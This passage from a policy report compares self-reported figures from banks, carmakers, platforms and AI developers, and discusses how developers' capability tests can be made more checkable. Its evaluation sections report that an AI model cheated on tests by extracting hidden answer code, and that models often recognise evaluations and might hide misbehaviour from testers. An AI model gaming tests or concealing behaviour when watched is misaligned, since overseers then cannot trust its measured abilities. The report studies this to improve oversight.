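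But light is a rough measure of output. A good harvest adds to GDP but hardly any light, while connecting villages to the electricity grid may add a lot of light but little GDP. If autocracies and democracies differ in these ways, honest statistics could produce the same gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity didn't explain it. The gap also widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections, which is hard to explain by differences in farming or electrification.

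An unmeasured difference between the two kinds of country could still account for part of the gap. Older satellites were also poor at detecting further growth in city centres that were already very bright. The 35% is an average, so it doesn't show that a particular government lied in a particular year. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had earlier estimated that dictatorships overstated annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez's figure falls in that range if true growth is 3%, but both studies use night lights, so they share the weaknesses of that data.

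### Benford's law

Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with each digit in many large collections of data:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Here d is the first digit, from 1 to 9. About 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. For example, a town whose population grows by 7% a year takes about 34 years to grow from 10,000 to 100,000. Its population starts with a 1 for about ten of those years and with a 9 for only a year and a half. People who make up numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

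Benford's law works best when the figures range over several powers of ten and nobody has set a minimum or maximum. It doesn't apply to adults' heights in centimetres, most of which start with 1, to test scores out of 100, or to one city's pollution readings if nearly all of them fall between 50 and 200. An analyst must therefore show that honest figures of the same kind would follow the law before treating a departure from it as suspicious.

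The Benford's law test also needs a lot of data. In a return with 40 figures, about 12 should begin with 1, but anything from 7 to 17 would be normal. The test also misses some simple frauds. If a company cut every figure by a fifth, the results would follow Benford's law about as well as the originals.

In 2011 the economist Bernhard Rauch and colleagues compared economic statistics that EU countries had reported for 1999 to 2009 with Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit appears in many kinds of data. Greece's figures departed furthest from the law. This is limited evidence that the test detects false figures, because Greece had already had to revise its deficit sharply upwards and one country will always rank last. The test can help an auditor choose which accounts to examine first. It would be of little use for AI incident reports, which contain few numbers, or for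 capability reports, where many of the results are percentages.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI incident reports is the Standing General Order, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and required an updated report on the tenth day. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days in June 2025.

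On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out that its car had then dragged the pedestrian. A reader of the reports would have thought that another driver had caused the crash and that Cruise's car had stopped. The omission was material because the dragging was the car's own mistake and the part of the crash most relevant to whether other Cruise cars were safe.

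Cruise said it had played the full video to regulators the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate concluded in January 2024 that connection problems had probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video, and that Cruise's staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm nevertheless found that the evidence didn't establish intent to mislead regulators.

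Federal prosecutors reached a different conclusion. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million that September, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator in June. Lawyers initially disagreed about whether the omission was deliberate, even though the crash happened on a public street and they had a video and access to the company's employees.

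In August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" (a review of whether a company has met its legal duties) after noticing that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA also planned to check whether any reports were still missing and whether those it had received were complete. It had announced no findings by the end of 2025.

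Tesla's explanation could well be true. If so, nobody meant to delay the reports, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse a company that should have tested its system. NHTSA found the delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date its report arrived. To decide whether Tesla broke the deadline, the agency must also use Tesla's own records to establish when the company received notice of each crash.

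### What California would have to prove

California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties.

The Attorney General would have to show that the developer made a false or misleading statement on one of these subjects. A false account of a small security breach might fall outside the ban if it had little to do with catastrophic risk. A report like Cruise's could qualify as misleading, because a partial account can mislead even if each sentence in it is true. Complete silence isn't a statement, so the ban doesn't cover it.

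The error must also be material, a term SB 53 doesn't define. In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important. A court could ask the same about a reasonable regulator. By that standard, giving the wrong release date for a model would probably not be material, but misreporting a failed test of its safeguards probably would be.

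The law's exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe, but had ignored its own test results, could still be liable. The state therefore doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so such a case is easier to make than the criminal one against Cruise. A case over a true result from a favourable test is harder, because the developer can argue that its choice of method was reasonable.

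To win, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the developer's staff knew when they wrote the statement. An employee might supply it, and the Attorney General has general powers to subpoena documents. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep their test logs or the internal messages about them, so the most useful records may no longer exist.

The crash-reporting rules helped here by requiring Cruise to file again after ten days and describe the crash a second time, when it could hardly claim that it was still finding out what had happened. In California, amending an incident report is optional, so a developer never has to give a second account.

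## Capability figures the reporter measures itself

Workplace injuries happen whether or not the employer counts them, but a model's score on a hacking test exists only because someone ran the test. A developer that runs the test itself picks the tasks, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's ability, sets the scoring rules and chooses which runs to present. Through these choices it can make the test favourable, and a true result from a favourable test is hard to challenge.

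Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task on 30% of its attempts, with each attempt independent of the others. Its expected score is 30% if it gets one attempt, 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if it gets five and any success counts, and 0.2% (0.3⁵) if all five must succeed. All three figures are accurate. The 83% matters most if an attacker can keep trying until something works, and the 0.2% if a customer needs the right answer every time. A regulator who sees only one of these figures, without the scoring rule, could greatly overestimate or underestimate how reliably the model performs the task.

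Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. A model given a plain instruction and an hour of computing may fail at something it could do with better tools, more time or its refusals switched off. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than a passed test is that it has one.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have given regulators figures of this kind for decades, and researchers have been able to compare some of them with what happened next.

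A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum, and banks usually want to keep that minimum low because capital is expensive to raise. The basic rule for a loan is

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Under the traditional "standard approach", an ordinary company loan has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €10 million requires €800,000 of capital. In 2007 Germany adopted the international Basel II rules, which let a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. With the rules' usual values for the other inputs, an estimate of 1% gives a risk weight of about 92% and an estimate of 0.5% gives about 70%. Halving the estimate cuts the capital required for this loan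 from about €739,000 to €557,000.

A supervisor can't show that a bank's estimate of one company's probability of default is wrong, because the company will either default or not, and the estimate allows for both. Errors become visible only across thousands of loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates with actual defaults in the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012, and found that banks had systematically underreported their risk.

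Their method depended on an accident of timing. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates set its capital and others whose estimates didn't. The 2021 working paper by Behn and colleagues gives the details for the 45 banks that chose the new approach:

| | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
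| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.1% to 3.0%, depending on the year | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

These could have been different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that each company would default. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital requirement than where it did not, which was enough to cut the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for their model-based loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

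The surprise of the financial crisis probably doesn't explain the gap, because the loans in the right-hand column went through the same crisis and the banks did not underestimate their risk. The gap also persisted until 2012, well into Germany's recovery. The strongest evidence is that the banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its risk estimate didn't fall. The bias was larger in loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. It seems that nobody went back and changed the numbers, but the models became less accurate once a low estimate saved money. Although their estimates were too low overall, the models were good at telling weak borrowers from strong ones, which may be partly why supervisors approved them.

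An AI developer could end up with flattering results in a similar way, without anyone making a dishonest decision. Staff will probably look hard for a mistake in a test that gives an alarming score, and may look less hard when the score is reassuring.

### Trading losses as a check

Banks also report the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss is a breach. The bank's capital requirement is at least three times its value at risk, measured over ten days. A bank with too many breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a multiplier of up to four.

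A quarter has about 63 trading days, so accurate reports should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013 and found an average of 0.54. This was slightly below the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 in 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

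When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, so its reports were least reliable when it could least afford to hold more capital. Weak banks may also have had weak models, so Begley and colleagues tested this explanation using the rule that penalties start at the fifth breach in a year. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty's cost. Banks just over the threshold went on to have almost five times as many breaches as those just under it. This is consistent with banks responding to the penalty, although some may have reached five breaches because their models had recently got worse.

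Banks can lower the risk figure they report through individually defensible choices, such as how many years of past prices to feed into the model and how to simulate losses. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* used hand-collected data on these choices and found that banks with little equity tended to pick less conservative methods.

Regulators still use breaches to correct the reports. During a turbulent quarter for markets in 2025, American banks had their most breaches since 2021, and JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

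AI regulators have no comparable check. Trading results test a bank's estimate about 250 times a year, but a claim that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon may not get a real test until a disaster happens. The closest substitute would be to count how often outsiders get a model to do something its developer reported it couldn't do. A developer with many such cases would have to test more thoroughly or leave a wider safety margin, as a bank with many breaches has to hold more capital.

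### The same portfolio, different answers

Two banks may report different risks because they hold different investments or because they measure risk differently. To separate these causes, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, gave a group of banks the same imaginary investments and asked each to calculate the risk.

The first exercise, described in the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), covered 15 banks and mostly simple investments. The gap between the highest and lowest answers was substantial, though about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that national supervisors had imposed. Seventeen banks completed a second round, which used more realistic portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the mean,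 according to the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). This time nearly all the variation came from the banks' own modelling choices. Standardising three of these choices, including the length of the price history, removed about a third of the variation in value at risk.

In a similar exercise for loans, 32 banks rated the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) estimated that these differences could move an outlier bank's capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%.

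The exercises couldn't show which banks were right, because imaginary portfolios make no real losses. If every bank had used the same mistaken assumption, their answers would have agreed. The exercises do show how much a reported figure depends on who calculates it, and a regulator could run a similar exercise for AI at little cost. It could give several developers and outside laboratories the same openly available model and ask each to report how well the model hacks. The spread of the answers would indicate how seriously to take a small difference between two developers' reports.

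### The output floor

In response to these findings, the Basel Committee proposed better disclosure, fewer modelling choices and more uniform supervision. In 2017 its members also agreed on an "output floor", under which a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

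Suppose the standard approach gives €100 billion. A bank whose models give €55 billion must use €72.5 billion, even if its models are right. A bank that has lowered its reported figure from the true €90 billion to €75 billion is unaffected. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, but it doesn't detect them, and it penalises some banks whose assets really are safe.

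Support for the floor has since weakened, most surprisingly in the United States, whose officials had insisted on it in the 2017 negotiations (*Europe's next chore*). In March 2026 American regulators proposed rules without a general floor, which should become final later in the year according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). But the proposal would also abolish the "advanced approaches" based on banks' internal models, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). The think tank CEPS (2026) points out that this is very different from keeping the models and dropping the floor, since American banks would use their own models mainly for trading risk.

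The EU has applied most of the new rules since January 2025, and Mondaq notes that it has given banks until 2032 to adjust fully to the output floor. The EU may still weaken the floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares the options and finds that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033. CEPS thinks the case for any such change is flimsy. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will start applying most of them on 1 January 2027 (Eurofi, 2026). It plans to phase in the floor fully by 2030 (Eurofi, 2025).

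The computing threshold in the American AI laws is somewhat like a floor, because a developer can't escape it by reporting low test scores. A regulator could go further and assume that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's previous one unless the developer shows otherwise. Like the output floor, this rule would sometimes be unfair, but it would make a weak test less useful to the developer.

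### When the product recognises the test

Regulators have long approved new cars using laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

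Another laboratory could have repeated the official emissions test correctly and still got the same wrong result. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads, publishing the results in May 2014. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the emissions limit, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

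Carmakers also got flattering results without such software, for instance by testing with low-friction tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests, estimated that European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and added road tests for some pollutants. In 2024 the European Commission checked the new figures against data from onboard fuel meters and found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official ratings.

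An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw "substantial situational awareness", including reasoning about the test environment.

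This is good evidence that models can often recognise a test, but much weaker evidence that they then hide dangerous abilities. METR (2026) was mildly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would have caught something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Unlike a low pollution reading on the road, a low score on a misbehaviour test is therefore hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems.

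### How far the method moves an AI result

METR had been trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". It gives a model software tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

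| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The lowest estimate of GPT-5.6's capability puts it roughly level with an older rival, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate is about 24 times that, and implies the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

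None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low whenever the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The best choice also depends on the question. A customer who wants working software should count a cheat as a failure, whereas someone worried about hacking might count breaking into the test's hidden files as skill. METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement.

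A model's score can depend as much on the software around the model as on how the test is scored. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A model takes it through a "harness", software that passes the model information and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI to manage which information stays available to the model.

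ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score. The higher score is arguably more useful to a safety regulator, because people who want to misuse a model will also look for the best harness. A report that gave only the lower score would be accurate but badly understate what the model could do.

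### When outsiders test the same model

Comparing a developer's results with an outside evaluator's results for the same model gives some idea of how much the developer's choices affect the score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The research group Epoch AI, which created the problems, tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had not hidden the lower performance, since its December results included a score close to Epoch's, but its headline figure came from a model and method that weren't available to customers.

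In other cases the two sides have agreed. In November 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to speed up AI research was below the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. METR also considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with the top of its range at 5 hours 50 minutes.

The agreement over GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again puts the model below "High" for self-improvement. METR concluded only that the model didn't reach "Critical", a higher level, which would be true even if the model were at "High". METR also relied partly on test scores from OpenAI, because its own measurement had failed, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. METR's judgement is therefore compatible with OpenAI's but doesn't independently confirm it.

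These few cases can't show how often developers' results hold up. Outside evaluators tend to test well-known models from companies that give them access, and those companies' reports may be better than average.

### High scores for customers, low scores for regulators

A bank nearly always gains from reporting low risk, so its supervisor can expect errors to understate risk. An AI developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. Customers and investors reward high scores, but a high score for a dangerous skill can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Both incentives may apply to the same skill, since a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is valuable to customers but could also be used for attacks.

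One would therefore expect a developer to use its best harness for results it advertises and to try less hard on results that could trigger a safety threshold. The evidence for this is limited. The o3 and Astra cases fit the prediction about advertised results, but GPT-5.6 is evidence against the one about safety thresholds. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both hacking and biological and chemical risk, although this meant extra safeguards. It still released them, so it may not have had enough reason to avoid a High rating. A rating that stopped a release would be a harder test of the company's honesty.

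The German banks' interest rates suggest a way to check these reports. A regulator could compare what a developer reports about a model's dangerous abilities with what the developer tells customers or lets the model do at work. If a developer trusts a model to run experiments for days without supervision but reports that the model has little ability to automate research, the regulator should ask for an explanation.

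Two recent proposals would supply the necessary facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers state what tasks their internal models do, how long the models usually work without human steering, and what share of the company's internal computing they use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how much models contribute to real research as well as how they score on tests. A developer could choose these measures selectively too, but it would be awkward to understate a model's usefulness in reports to the government while promoting the model to investors.

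### What another tester would need to know

Delaney and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws give companies "significant discretion" over what goes into a report on internal use. For someone else to repeat a test, the report would have to state at least the following:

| Detail | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on | The o3 on sale wasn't the o3 in the announcement |
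| Version of the test, and any tasks left out | Leaving out METR's cheating runs removed several of the longest tasks |
| Harness and tools | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Attempts, time and computing power for each task | A 30% success rate can become 83% with five attempts |
| Prompts, and any extra training for the test | A failure may reflect how little the testers tried |
| Scoring rule, including the treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 or over 270 hours |
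| Results of every run, with the margin of error | A developer could show only its best or worst run |
| The score that would have crossed the safety threshold, fixed in advance | A developer could move the threshold after seeing the result |

Some of this should stay confidential. If a developer published its test questions, future models could learn the answers in training. A detailed account of how to draw out a dangerous skill might also help someone misuse it. The developer could give the regulator the full version and publish a summary.

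Even with all these details, a second tester is unlikely to get exactly the same number. Charnock and colleagues warn that tests of models on long, complex tasks are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. A regulator would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. The second tester also needs access to the model, which may be in use inside the company for weeks or months before anyone outside can try it.

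Repeating the developer's test can catch arithmetic errors, selective reporting and undisclosed help, but not a test that measures the wrong thing, as the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did. At least some outside checks should therefore use tasks the developer hasn't seen, or records of what the model did in ordinary work.

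## Reports that cannot be compared

Suppose one developer reports 3 escapes from a sandbox in a year and another reports 300. The first counts each episode once, however many agents took part, and the second counts every agent. If the rules don't specify which to count, both numbers are correct. But adding them is meaningless because it mixes episodes with agents, and the second developer isn't necessarily less safe. If the first developer starts counting agents next year, its figure could jump even though its models behave as before.

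Reports like these are inconsistent rather than inaccurate, because the developers use different definitions. Each report may be defensible on its own, but nobody can add up the figures or use them to rank the companies or follow a trend.

When figures differ between companies, or from year to year at one company, part of the difference may be real. Comparing two reports on the same facts removes that possibility, so any gap must come from definitions, methods or mistakes. Bank supervisors applied this principle by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio.

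### Takeovers in self-driving cars

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the times a car left automated mode. The official definition, quoted by VentureBeat, covered failures of the technology and cases where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over. Drivers often take over as a precaution, so companies had to judge whether safety had required it.

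Apple's result for 2018 depended almost entirely on that judgement. Its cars had one disengagement every 1.1 miles on the full count, but only one every 2,005 miles if Apple counted just the "important" ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Waymo (2019) reported one every 11,017 miles for the same year. Apple's rate was about 10,000 times Waymo's on the full count and five and a half times on the narrower one. Neither ratio compares the two systems fairly, because the companies may have counted differently and tested on different roads.

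Apple's trend is also hard to interpret. Apple told the state in a letter that it expected future reports to focus on "Important Disengagements", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design*. Fortune (2021) gives Apple's later figures as one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and every 145 miles in 2020. The 2019 figure would be a hundredfold improvement on 1.1 miles but a steep decline from 2,005. The increase from 118 to 145 is better evidence of progress, provided Apple counted the same way in both years.

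*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. It adds that the takeover rate may fall as test drivers come to trust a car, even if the software hasn't changed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the reports also excluded private roads, simulations and tests outside California, so two companies could have left very different amounts of their testing unreported. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) never presented the figures as a ranking, though journalists and companies used them as one.

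The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). The agency said it had dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary ones, which is wider than the definition VentureBeat quoted. The regulator's two descriptions of its own rule may help explain why companies counted disengagements differently.

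Companies must now report takeovers only when a test driver responds to a system failure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking and immobilised vehicles among the new measures. These are probably better, since a car's sensors can record hard braking without relying on anyone's judgment. But the old and new figures measure different things, so they do not form a continuous series.

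### Europe's two records of content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to send a public database a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, and to publish periodic reports with totals. Researchers can therefore check a platform's filings against each other.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from September 2023. X, formerly Twitter, marked every record as involving no automation, but in its own report it attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automated systems. TikTok classed 95% of its removals as automated in the database and 45% in its own report, although the two periods only partly overlapped.

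Some mismatches came from how platforms interpreted a term. In its reports, Meta described removing content from Facebook and Instagram without human involvement, yet it marked none of its database records as "fully automated". Trujillo and colleagues disagree with Meta's choice of "partially", but suggest that Meta may have made it because its staff check the systems' accuracy. Snapchat recorded several hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", the DSA's term for officially appointed organisations that report illegal content, before the authorities had appointed any. It apparently meant members of its own programme of the same name.

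*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examined four Instagram reports. In the third, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations, while the database held 12.6 million. In the fourth, it reported 18.5 million, while the database held 23.7 million. Because the gap changed direction, researchers can't correct one source by applying a fixed percentage to the other.

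Instagram's totals are also hard to compare over time. It reported 37.0 million content removals in its second report and 12.1 million in its third, a fall of 67%. Spam accounted for nearly all of the fall. Without it, removals fell by only about 6%, from 7.4 million to 6.9 million. The first report had no separate spam figure, so nobody can repeat the calculation for the year before. By the fourth report Instagram had merged drugs and firearms into one category, so they could no longer be tracked separately.

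### What the common template changed

TikTok's first report covered one month, X's covered 54 days and Meta's covered 159 days. From July 2025, new rules set common six-month periods, categories and file formats for the largest platforms, as the European Commission explains in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). When the first harmonised reports came out, the Commission wrote in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that it was "now possible to easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

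That was too optimistic. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the new reports with 630 million database records for the second half of 2025. The two sources should have given similar numbers of decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
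|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The database shows YouTube taking fewer of these decisions than Snapchat, while the reports show it taking more. Different labels can't fully explain the gap between Snapchat's two figures, because Snapchat sent the database only 2.45 million records in total. The comparison doesn't establish which source is right, and it can't reveal decisions that a platform left out of both.

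The template helped. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest gave totals that agreed to within about 10%, and researchers could compare the files by computer instead of copying figures from reports by hand. But the template standardised the headings without settling what some of them meant. X still marked almost all its records as involving no automation, and Meta still marked none as fully automated.

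### Both sides of an arms deal

The UN Register of Conventional Arms allows a stronger check than the DSA comparisons, because two governments describe the same trade, rather than one company describing the same decisions twice. Since the early 1990s, the UN has asked governments to report their yearly exports and imports of seven categories of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. The exporter's entry for a deal should match the importer's, and checking this is called mirror comparison.

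An exporter and an importer can report the same arms transfer differently without either lying, because some governments count a transfer when the weapons leave the exporting country and others when they arrive or change ownership. Suppose an exporter reports 40 armoured vehicles for 2024, but the importer reports 25 for 2024 and 15 for 2025. The reports disagree for 2024 but match over the two years. If the importer never reports the other 15, it may have put them in another category, made a mistake or concealed them. Analysts can compare the reports to find deals to ask about, but they can't tell from the comparison alone which government is wrong.

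The Register's rules have also changed. In 2003 governments lowered the minimum calibre for reportable artillery from 100 millimetres to 75. A country that bought fifty 81-millimetre mortars every year would have reported none of them before the change and all fifty after it.

Mirror comparison checks the exporter's figure for a deal against the importer's, so both must report it. The Register is voluntary, and far fewer governments take part now than in the early 2000s, when more than 100 did each year.

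An AI incident that affects outsiders could also produce two reports, one from the developer and one from the victim. The published accounts of the Hugging Face breach give 700 agents and more than 17,000 automated actions. A regulator can't check one figure against the other because they count different things. It could compare the times of entry, the systems entered and the files copied if both companies had to report them and the victim had noticed the break-in. A developer may also have to report one incident to California, New York and the European Commission, and those authorities could compare the reports if their confidentiality rules allowed it.

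### What AI model reports have in common

Developers' accounts of chemical and biological risk are among the most detailed parts of their system cards, but they are still hard to compare. *What Do Model Reports Say About Their ChemBio Benchmark Evaluations?* (Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers reported results from chemical or biological tests, and each gave some useful details that the others left out. None did well at providing sample test material or fully listing the conditions under which it had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

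Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. All three date from spring 2025, so they are weak evidence of current practice. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still found that public information rarely included the precise conditions of a test.

Reed and colleagues used a reporting standard called STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues had published earlier in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they ran the model, and how they interpreted the result. This makes a single result much easier to judge, but STREAM doesn't make developers run the same test, so two developers could follow it fully and still publish scores that nobody can compare.

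The returns under the G7's Hiroshima Process have the same problem, but worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched this voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer common questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, mostly in their own words. The OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) examined 20 of these returns and found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices. That may be true, but larger companies also have more staff to write good answers. Without common measures, such as the share of agent runs a company reviews, readers can't easily tell whether a company has better practices or just describes them better.

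It isn't clear that AI reports are improving. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project that scores how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new criteria and assessed some companies for the first time.

### A fixed core and a free annex

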